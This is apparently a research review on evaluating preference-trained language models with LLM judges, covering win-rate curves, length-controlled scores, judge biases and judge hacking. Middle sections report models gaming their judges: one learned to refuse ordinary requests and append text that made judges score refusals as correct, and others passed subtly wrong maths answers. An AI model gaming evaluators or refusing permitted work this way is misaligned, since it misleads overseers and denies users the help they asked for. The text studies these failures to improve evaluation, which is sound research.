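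The preferred learning rates give some indirect evidence about how much training is best. For the 4B, 8B and 14B models, the highest chat scores came from a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, at or near the bottom of the range tested. This suggests that judges don't simply reward the model that has moved furthest from the SFT model, since the highest rates should then have scored best. The best rates for the static benchmarks were five to ten times higher. Choosing by judge scores alone may therefore sacrifice some ability elsewhere, and Mahadik and colleagues advise checking the static benchmarks for losses.

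Across all eleven benchmarks, the best shared setting for the 8B and 14B models used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback, compared with 1 × 10⁻⁶ on the Olmo 3 data. Each dataset's best setting was the worst of the nine on the other, and Mahadik and colleagues conclude that settings do not carry over between datasets. But an UltraFeedback run lasted only about 469 steps, less than a quarter as many as a run on the Olmo 3 data. With four times the learning rate, the sum of the learning rate over all steps was nearly the same, so the models may have needed a similar amount of training on both datasets. This is only a guess, because the best β also differed and the best learning rates were at the edges of the grid.

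### What it costs

Barla and colleagues dismiss early stopping by win rate, saying it is "impossible to monitor" during training. They use this to argue for their own method, PEPO, which trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers to which all the models assign a high probability.

Developers can measure a model's win rate during training. Hugging Face's *WinRateCallback*, part of a widely used open-source training library, generates answers to held-out prompts at each evaluation step of a DPO run, has a judge compare them with the reference model's answers, and logs the win rate. Barla and colleagues also measured win rate after every epoch. For their 8B model, generating and judging the answers took about 30 minutes on one GPU with PEPO, which generates more slowly than a single model. An epoch of ordinary DPO took 3.6 hours.

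A fairer objection is that judging takes too much compute to do often. Mahadik and colleagues report that training took 8,454 hours on H100 GPUs and evaluation took 3,395, or about 29% of the total. The evaluation covered eleven benchmarks and two judges at about eleven checkpoints per run, far more than a developer needs to draw one win-rate curve.

The compute needed for evaluation also hardly depends on the size of the model being trained. In the main Qwen3 runs, evaluation took about 41 GPU-hours per run at 0.6B and 36 at 14B, while training rose from 23 GPU-hours to 165. Evaluation therefore used more compute than training for the smallest model, but only about a fifth as much for the largest, where a badly chosen run wastes the most compute.

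## The case that judges fail once a model is trained to please them

The judges that ranked Mahadik and colleagues' DPO runs consistently did not supply the training reward. When a judge supplies the reward, training pushes the model toward answers that the judge overrates. Other judges may overrate the same answers, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the model has improved.

### A gold score that rose for the wrong reason

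Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, followed Gao and colleagues' design, treating a stronger judge's scores as the truth. This stronger judge, called the gold judge, was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while the others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

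The small judges then supplied the reward for training Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B with GRPO. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, normally without a KL penalty. The gold judge scored checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, the training reward climbed and reached the maximum of 9 in most runs, while the gold score rose and then fell badly. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but no size prevented it. With the 14B judge, neither a KL penalty (at weights from 0.001 to 0.1) nor grading criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt made much difference.

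With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score rose as well. It improved slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A developer watching this curve would probably conclude that the earlier checkpoints were undertrained and keep training.

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from the Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that the model consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. The gold judge rated such answers highly, although its instructions were to mark down answers crafted to win a high score. Rewriting the instructions to target this behaviour did not help.

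The same model also did well in creative writing on Arena-Hard, which uses different prompts and has GPT-4.1 compare answers in pairs. It scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics, it scored only 39.1% against o3-mini. Another Llama model, trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, also learned to write text that misled the judge. It scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3.

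These scores already include Arena-Hard's correction for answer length and formatting. The correction lowered the second model's creative-writing score from 99.2% to 90.8%, but raised the first model's from 85.6% to 89.6%. Because it adjusts only for length and formatting, it does not remove an advantage that comes from something else.

The benchmark was not fully independent, because OpenAI made both its judge, GPT-4.1, and the gold judge, and the two may share weaknesses. A judge from another company might have scored the model lower. Qwen models trained the same way did not match Llama's Arena-Hard results, so the outcome also depends on the starting model. The published comparison of KL penalties covers only a non-reasoning judge, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have stopped the exploit under a reasoning judge. Even so, a model that had become useless scored well on the training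 reward, the gold judge and a well-known benchmark.

### Accurate judges can still be exploited

Before training the models, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
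|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 89.3 | high |

Two judges with an agreement of about 86 led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement led to a low gold score. This is probably because a small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also picks up its errors, so a model that learns to fool the copy can fool the original too. Without the imitation stage, the small judge shares fewer of the gold judge's errors. The gold score then falls when a model learns to fool the small judge, which at least warns the developer.

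Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also found that a judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a model would learn to exploit it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, yet the model learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems. Another was 93.3% accurate, and the model exploited it in only one of three runs.

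A better predictor was how often the starting model wrote each kind of bad answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. Suppose a judge accepts one kind 90% of the time, but the model writes it once in 10,000 answers. The judge accepts another kind 60% of the time, and the model writes it once in 100. The second kind earns a reward about 67 times as often, so training is likely to reinforce it first. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the kind with the highest product came first.

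Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the model to write such answers occasionally. When they didn't, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which flaw a model will exploit than about how soon exploitation will start in a normal run.

Testing a judge's accuracy before training can still rule out a bad judge, but it can't guarantee that a good one will stay reliable. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, using judges that saw no reference answer. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Outcomes still varied widely. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each used to train the same model, ended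 up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of its wrong answers.

### Evaluator, labeller or reward

The risk depends on how the judge was used in training, and is lowest when the judge only evaluates finished checkpoints. Picking the best of ten checkpoints by judge score optimises for that score only very weakly, and the model itself is never trained to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

The risk is greater if the judge also labelled the preference data. The model then learns the judge's own preferences along with everything else in the labels, and both raise the score that judge gives. With DPO on a fixed set of pairs, though, the model can't try a new kind of answer and learn that the judge rewards it. Using the judge as the reward, as Wang did, allows this and so carries the most risk. Having the judge label fresh answers from each new checkpoint partly allows it too.

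Liu and colleagues' gold judge doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases. It never scored answers for the training reward, but the judges that did had learned from its scores and reasoning. A judge's absence from the training loop therefore isn't enough to show that it is independent.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favors a model trained on data the judge generated. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B on data from GPT-4o and another on data from Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two copies' answers. The leakage score measures how much better each copy did when the judge was the model that had generated its training data. If a copy's win rate averages 50% across the two judges, a leakage score of 10% corresponds to 55% from that model and 45% from the other.

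The leakage score was 23.6% when the judges had written the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. When they had only labelled pairs for DPO, it averaged 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. The DPO result comes from one student model and one pair of judges. Fine-tuning data from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 produced almost no leakage. Part of the score may also not be an error, because a model trained on one judge's preferences should score higher with that judge than with another. The higher score is a bias only where people don't share those preferences.

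Zheng and colleagues' Zephyr runs had this overlap, since GPT-4 labelled the pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. If leakage were 2.7%, a judge without the overlap would have given the final model an LC win rate of about 16.4% instead of 17.3%. That difference would be a small part of the 8.6 points gained from training, although the judges in the two studies differ.

Li and colleagues did not track leakage from checkpoint to checkpoint, but they found that it increased with the share of judge-written answers in the fine-tuning data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. If leakage also builds up during preference training, it would make the curve steeper than it should be. Leakage already present in the SFT model would raise the scores of all the checkpoints, including the starting one.

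### Which biases change during training

A judge's bias cancels out in a comparison between checkpoints if it stays constant from one to the next. Position bias, self-preference and style bias differ in how likely they are to stay constant.

**Position bias** is a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders. The share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.3 for GPT-4.1 and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Repeating the test would not have exposed Qwen3 8B's bias, because its verdicts were highly consistent. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the order reversed the winner in 55.4% of cases with four older families of open models.

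Randomising the order of the answers stops position bias from favouring either model, but the bias still moves the measured win rate towards 50%. If a judge ignores the content of 40% of pairs and picks by position, a true win rate of 80% is measured as 68%. The size of this effect can also change during a run. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality.

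Suppose the opponent is the SFT model. Early in training, the checkpoint's true win rate is 55%, but the answers are hard to tell apart and the judge decides 60% of verdicts by position, so the measured win rate is 52%. Later, the true rate is 80%, the judge decides only 20% of verdicts by position, and the measured rate is 74%. The measured rates capture 2 points of the 5-point early gain and 22 points of the 25-point later gain, which would make early training look less productive than it was.

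**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) showed that many measurements have exaggerated it. Earlier tests counted how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was worse. But a judge that answered a question badly may also be bad at judging other answers to it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

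A smaller self-preference remains. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers 4.9 points more support than another model's, and Gemma 2 9B gave its own 22.9 points more. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, even after adjustments for position and generosity. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task designed to avoid the usual mixing of style and quality in generated text, and found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know whose work they were scoring. This suggests that the preference comes at least partly from how the answers are written.

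Awuni and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Judges gave models from their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support than other judges gave the same models. They also predicted text from their own family more easily. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this does not prove that predictability caused the effect.

A judge's fixed preference for its own model family should mostly cancel when checkpoints are compared, but how predictable their answers are to the judge can change. Training on pairs from the judge's family might make each checkpoint's wording more predictable to the judge than the last. This is a guess, because Awuni and colleagues compared model families, not checkpoints, but it is easy to check by computing the judge's average log-probability per token for each checkpoint's answers.

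**Style bias** is the most likely to change, because preference training often changes style a great deal, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how stylistic features affect 18 judges. It took pairs of answers that people had already compared, added a feature such as attractive formatting to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. It then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

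Formatting overturned 22% of correct verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14% from o4-mini. Agreeing with or flattering the user overturned 8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 15% of o4-mini's. Some of these reversals are noise, since verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Across all twelve biases in the test, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, which lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points. Large differences were again not visible in accuracy alone. Two reward models were both right about 83% of the time on the original pairs, yet the rewritten pairs overturned 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

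More comparisons by the same judge won't solve this. If a checkpoint starts using more headings and wins more often, the headings may have made its answers clearer, or the judge may favour headings regardless of clarity. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that comparison data alone cannot separate these explanations. A panel of judges can also share a bias. For example, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

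### Would reading the answers catch it?

The obvious objection to Liu and colleagues' result is that nobody would have released that model after reading a few of its answers. A refusal to write an ordinary essay is hard to miss, and by the end of training a single answer would probably have revealed the problem. The objection is right about crude exploits, and reading a few answers at every checkpoint takes very little time.

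Reading a sample of answers works less well early on, when an exploit is still rare. If the exploit appears in one answer in 20, a developer who reads 20 answers has a 36% chance of missing it. If it appears in one in 100, the chance of missing it is 82%.

Wang's runs are a harder case because the wrong answers looked normal. In one, the model worked correctly through a problem about three people's drawings, then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted the answer. In a run where Wang compared lengths, the wrong answers the judge accepted averaged 186 tokens and those it rejected averaged 183. KL was little use as a warning either. In two of the combinations, it was only about 5 to 16 nats when the exploitation became clear, far below the 100 nats at which quality peaked in Ono and colleagues' runs.

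When the smaller model was trained against a weak 1.5B judge, the share of its held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. Checking the sums in a few answers would have been enough to reveal the problem. With the larger model and a 7B judge, acceptance rose from 66% to 78%, but accuracy was 61% both before and after training. The larger model still had room to improve, since rewarding correct answers instead raised its accuracy by about 5 points. Someone reading the judge-trained model's answers would have found them no worse than before and might reasonably have taken the higher acceptance rate as a sign of improvement.

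Human readers can be fooled too, though the best-known evidence is in dispute. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check answers about long texts and programming problems. Preference training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. False approvals rose much less when the models were rewarded for true correctness. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, blame much of the result on serious bugs in the training set-up. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim, though they acknowledge that this evidence is partial. Wang's result doesn't depend on this dispute, since readers can miss an arithmetic slip just because they are in a hurry.

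Comparing the judge with careful human ratings is a stronger check than reading a few answers. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) made this comparison in an experiment where language models supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores. Three people rated 150 answers from 11 models without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The evaluation judge's rankings agreed with the raters' rankings about as well as the raters agreed with one another. So a judge can still be useful when another judge supplies the reward, at least for tracking relative changes.

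Human labels can also correct a judge's average score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate how often the judge accepts good and bad answers, then uses those rates to adjust the judge's scores on a much larger sample. The method assumes that both samples come from the same model, an assumption that fails if a developer labels answers from one checkpoint and applies the correction to another.

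Wang's figures show how large the error can be when a correction uses outdated error rates. At the start, one 3B judge accepted 80% of the smaller model's correct answers and about 27% of its wrong ones. Later it accepted 86% of the wrong ones, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. If the judge still accepted 80% of the correct answers, its overall acceptance rate would be about 85%. Correcting that with the original error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 108%. That estimate is obviously wrong, but a smaller change in the judge's error rates would have produced a believable estimate that showed improvement when there was none. The labels used to measure those error rates therefore need to come from the checkpoints being compared.

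## Whether longer answers are better or only score better

When a checkpoint's answers get longer and its win rate rises, the extra text may have made the answers more useful, or the judge may favour long answers. The argument that learning is unfinished assumes the judge was rewarding length. If the longer answers were better, the early jump in win rate was real progress, and a flat curve afterwards probably means progress has slowed. Researchers usually try to separate these explanations with the length-controlled (LC) win rate.

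### How the correction works

Dubois and colleagues take the judge's verdicts on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and fit a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from a sum of terms:

> P(checkpoint wins) = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )

The model term is a single number for how good the checkpoint is compared with its opponent. The instruction term allows for some prompts being harder for the opponent than others. The length term is

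> φ · tanh( (checkpoint's length − opponent's length) / s )

where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length counts for less and less. If φ is 1.18, an answer one standard deviation longer than the opponent's adds 0.9 to the log-odds of winning, and one that is two standard deviations longer adds 1.14.

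After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, predict every verdict again and average the predictions. Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length term on a typical prompt is +0.9, and the instruction term is zero. The raw win rate is then σ(0.5), or 62%, and the LC win rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%. The judge usually prefers this checkpoint's answers, but the regression predicts that the checkpoint would usually lose if its answers were as long as the opponent's. The 40% is a prediction, because nobody shortens the answers and has the judge compare them again.

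The LC rate still behaves like a win rate, so swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%. Dubois and colleagues estimate each prompt's difficulty once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the existing scores. On a checkpoint curve, however, this means estimating the length effect, φ, again for every checkpoint, so some of the movement in an LC curve may come from changes in that estimate.

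### How well it did in its first tests

Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The raw win rate rose from 22.9% for concise answers to 64.3% for detailed ones, while the length-controlled (LC) win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer may leave out something useful.

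Dubois and colleagues also tried to cheat the correction by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only good answers about as long as the opponent's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a plain regression attributed the losses to short length and gave an LC rate of 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes as much as possible to the model term. This reduced the LC rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

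In the best-known result, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human ratings from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The Arena ratings at the time included the voters' own preference for long answers, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than the voters did.

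But these were 38 different models, not checkpoints of one run. Models from different developers can differ by tens of points, whereas neighbouring checkpoints may differ by one or two, so a correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence that the LC rate can rank checkpoints correctly. The Arena is also an imperfect standard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises it for allowing undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores.

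### Raw and length-controlled scores over training

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked both scores through three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first round used existing answers. In each later round, the latest model generated pairs of new answers, a reward model selected the better answer in each pair, and DPO training continued from there. In one version, the second and third rounds included the same kind of length penalty that Park and colleagues used. They compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, which averaged 2,049 characters.

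| Stage | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 17.7% | 1,376 |
| Round 1 | 30.5% | 29.4% | 2,058 |
| Round 3, no length penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 |
| Round 2, with length penalty | 41.7% | 42.1% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 |

The starting model wrote less than GPT-4 Turbo, so the length correction raised its score. By the third round of training without the penalty, its answers were roughly 900 words, nearly three times as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, and the correction lowered its score by 12 points. (The paper's text gives the LC rate as 12%, but its table gives 45.5%, so the text apparently reports this gap by mistake.) About three-fifths of the raw gain after the first round remained after the correction.

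The runs with a length penalty are easier to interpret. Their answers were about as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, so the length correction barely changed their win rate, which still rose by about 20 points after the first round. Length cannot explain this improvement in the judge's verdicts. The penalised model also finished with a higher LC rate than the unpenalised one, which fits Park and colleagues' idea that learning to write more can displace other learning.

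However, the model did not improve on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, ordinary DPO scored 22.1%, while after three rounds the model scored 18.1% without the length penalty and 20.7% with it. The penalised model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 73.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. An LC rate of 50% on AlpacaEval's fairly simple prompts supports a much narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' description of the final model as reaching "GPT-4 level". This model, Storm-7B, is the one that collapsed when Zheng and colleagues moved its weights only slightly further.

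They also trained for more epochs on the first round's pairs and saw no significant gain in LC win rate after the first epoch. In this case, correcting for length did not reveal that the model was still learning while scores were flat. The later improvement came from new pairs.

### Where the prediction goes wrong

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if the checkpoint writes some short answers and some long ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this variation. If a checkpoint always writes much more than its opponent, the regression has to predict results for comparisons unlike any in the data.

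If every answer is between two and four standard deviations longer than the opponent's, the tanh value varies only from 0.96 to just under 1, so the length term is almost the same on every prompt. In the earlier example, the regression could establish that the terms add up to 0.5, but −0.4 plus 0.9 and 0.5 plus 0 would fit the data about equally well. The penalty on φ pushes the fit towards the second split, so the LC rate would probably stay close to the raw rate.

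D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that something like this affected one of their results. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with 20 combinations of data and training objective, and compared LC win rates with scores on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers. One model's LC win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain of the 20, while its answers grew by 1,883 characters. Its best checkpoints gained only 2.5 and 5.1 points on two versions of MixEval-Hard. The best model on MixEval-Hard gained 7.7 and 6.0 points on those versions, but its LC win rate rose by only 5.1 points.

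Another possible cause of the mismatch is that a model can get better at open-ended requests without learning more facts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest settling the matter by prompting the model for shorter or longer answers, which would supply the missing comparisons.

Such prompts can also change the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained to obey word limits had LC win rates from 23% to 29%, depending only on the requested length. For comparison, the last 60% of the data in Zheng and colleagues' Zephyr runs added 2.7 points. Tight limits may have made some answers worse, so part of the six-point range could reflect real differences in quality. Even so, a change in answer length between two checkpoints could change the LC rate by more than the gain a developer is trying to measure.

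### Comparing the correction with human votes

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared LC win rates with human judgements. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, to be detailed, or to give detailed, relevant and logical answers (the "quality" prompt). People and GPT-4 Turbo each compared these answers with the model's ordinary ones.

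They then repeated the comparisons with AdapAlpaca, their own version of the benchmark, which sorts answers into length ranges, each 200 words wide, and compares each answer with an opposing one from the same range. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an opposing answer for each range.

| Instruction | Raw, judge | LC, judge | Raw, people | Matched length, judge | Matched length, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
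| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Quality | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The length-controlled (LC) win rate was 24 points above the human win rate for concise answers and 17 points below it for the quality prompt. The uncorrected judge's win rate was within about 5 points of the human rate every time. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

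That comparison is a little unfair, because people judged answers of different lengths, whereas the LC rate estimates what would happen at equal length. The last column is a better standard. Compared with it, the LC rate is about 6 points too high for concise answers, 2 too low for detailed ones and 10 too low for the quality prompt. These errors are much smaller, but the last is still serious. People preferred the quality prompt's answers 59% of the time at similar lengths, while the LC rate of 49% would lead a reader to think the prompt made no difference.

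### When a better answer has to be longer

The length correction can remove a real gain even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose a checkpoint has something useful to add on half the prompts, where it writes longer answers than its opponent and wins 80% of the time. On the other half, its answers are the same length as its opponent's and it wins 50% of the time. Its true win rate is 65%, but because it wins more often when it writes more, the regression attributes the whole advantage to length. The LC win rate is then 50%, ignoring the instruction term and the penalty on φ.

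A developer looking at that LC curve would see no progress. The regression was supposed to remove the reward for padding, but it also removed the reward for additional useful content, because the two can't be distinguished from verdicts and lengths alone.

Hu and colleagues tested whether length alone is enough to win by repeating GPT-4's answer three times, which added no information. The win rate fell below 50%. Asking for answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lowered the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo therefore seems to prefer longer answers partly because they contain more information, which users often want.

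Newer judges also differ in how much they favour length. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five judges compared 50 answers with expanded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but meant to be no better. The table gives the share of verdicts favouring the longer version minus the share favouring the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
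| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the two negative values could be due to chance. When the shorter answer was cut off, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So a judge that ignores padding can still favor longer answers when the added text is useful, and changing the judge may help more than correcting its verdicts. A length effect estimated for one judge also may not apply to another, so *Skewed Score* (2025) proposes a regression with a separate length term for each judge.

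### Matching lengths or setting a limit

AdapAlpaca compares answers of similar length, so it doesn't have to predict the results of comparisons that were never made. Hu and colleagues used it to test three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO, which had lengthened the answers by about 80 words.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary win rate | Matched-length win rate | Share of the gain that remains, in log-odds |
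|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% | 53% |
| 13 billion | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% | 56% |
| 70 billion | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% | 67% |

In percentage points, between 68% and 84% of the gain remains, but the matched comparisons start from higher win rates, so the log-odds in the last column are a fairer measure. On either measure, longer answers account for some of the measured benefit of DPO but not all of it. The scores were taken only before and after training, so they can't show whether length inflated the gain more early in training than later.

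Matching answers by length has its own problems for a checkpoint curve. As the checkpoints' answers get longer, the opponent's answers change too, so the points on the curve are no longer measured against a fixed standard. If a checkpoint gave 700 words to a simple question, the opponent would be told to do the same, and the comparison would not penalize the padding they shared. The 200-word ranges are also wide. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won only 28% of comparisons with its own "matched" answers, perhaps because the shortest range covers everything from one word to 200.

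Another approach is to state a word limit in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* sets the limit for each prompt to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, then compares the tested model's answer with that one. Any answer over the limit loses automatically, so both answers have the same target and padding is useless. The paper also used these prompts, together with ordinary ones, to choose checkpoints and decide when to stop training.

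A win rate on these prompts also measures how well a model keeps to a word limit, which can obscure everything else it measures. Llama 2 70B won 4.6% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and 13.6% after training on word limits. But the first model broke the limit on 65.8% of prompts, and the second on only 7.1%. Among answers within the limit, the win rates were 13.5% and 14.6%. Nearly all the apparent difference in quality came from obeying the limit, so a report should give the violation rate alongside the win rate.

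Dubois and colleagues tested a simpler correction. They calculated a model's win rate separately for prompts where its answer was longer than its opponent's and prompts where it was shorter, then averaged the two. This average changed more than the LC rate when they asked models for concise or detailed answers, and cutting answers short could raise it by 41 points.

Researchers still used the LC regression in 2025 and 2026 despite its problems, for example in Olmo 3 and in Mahadik and colleagues' large comparison of DPO settings. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports raw and LC win rates side by side, and *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the regression to its own tests of personalised answers.

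### Controlling for style as well

Length control doesn't correct for headings or bold text, which the model in Geng and colleagues' experiment learned to add. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes a style control that therefore includes the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists in the regression, along with length. It measures each difference between two answers relative to their total, so the difference between 40 and 20 tokens counts for far more than the difference between 520 and 500.

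Style control also uses one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. Style control can therefore correct the score of a model that always writes long answers, using comparisons between other models. This requires assuming that extra length has the same effect whichever model writes the answer. Style control's designers acknowledge that length and quality may rise together, for instance when an answer includes its reasoning, and that their method can't separate the two.

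The Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control to emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, formatting and loading time.

The most influential feature depends on the judge. Length had by far the largest influence in the Arena's 2024 analysis, and *WorldPM* (2025) also found that it mattered more than formatting. But four of the five judges in Soumik's test strongly preferred formatted text to plain text with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

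Adding more controls does not necessarily make a ranking a better measure of ability. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from an arena run by the French government. Controlling for formatting, length and language features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

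### Human votes before and after more training

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most recent evidence from human votes. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model. Each agent then received the human votes on its model's answers and had three more days to improve the model. Nine of the ten used preference training in this second stage. People compared the models in separate arenas after each stage, with NVIDIA's own version of the model as a fixed reference.

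In the first arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. The share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Human voters, like language-model judges, therefore tended to prefer longer answers, but the votes alone can't show how much of that preference was for useful content.

After the first stage, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest human rating and a median answer of only 61 tokens. After the second stage, its median answer was 508 tokens, and its raw rating had risen from 386 points below NVIDIA's model to 81 below, a gain of 305 points. With style control, the gain was 172 points, so more than half the improvement remained. The model very likely did need to write longer answers than it had after the first stage. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with style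 control while its answers stayed about the same length.

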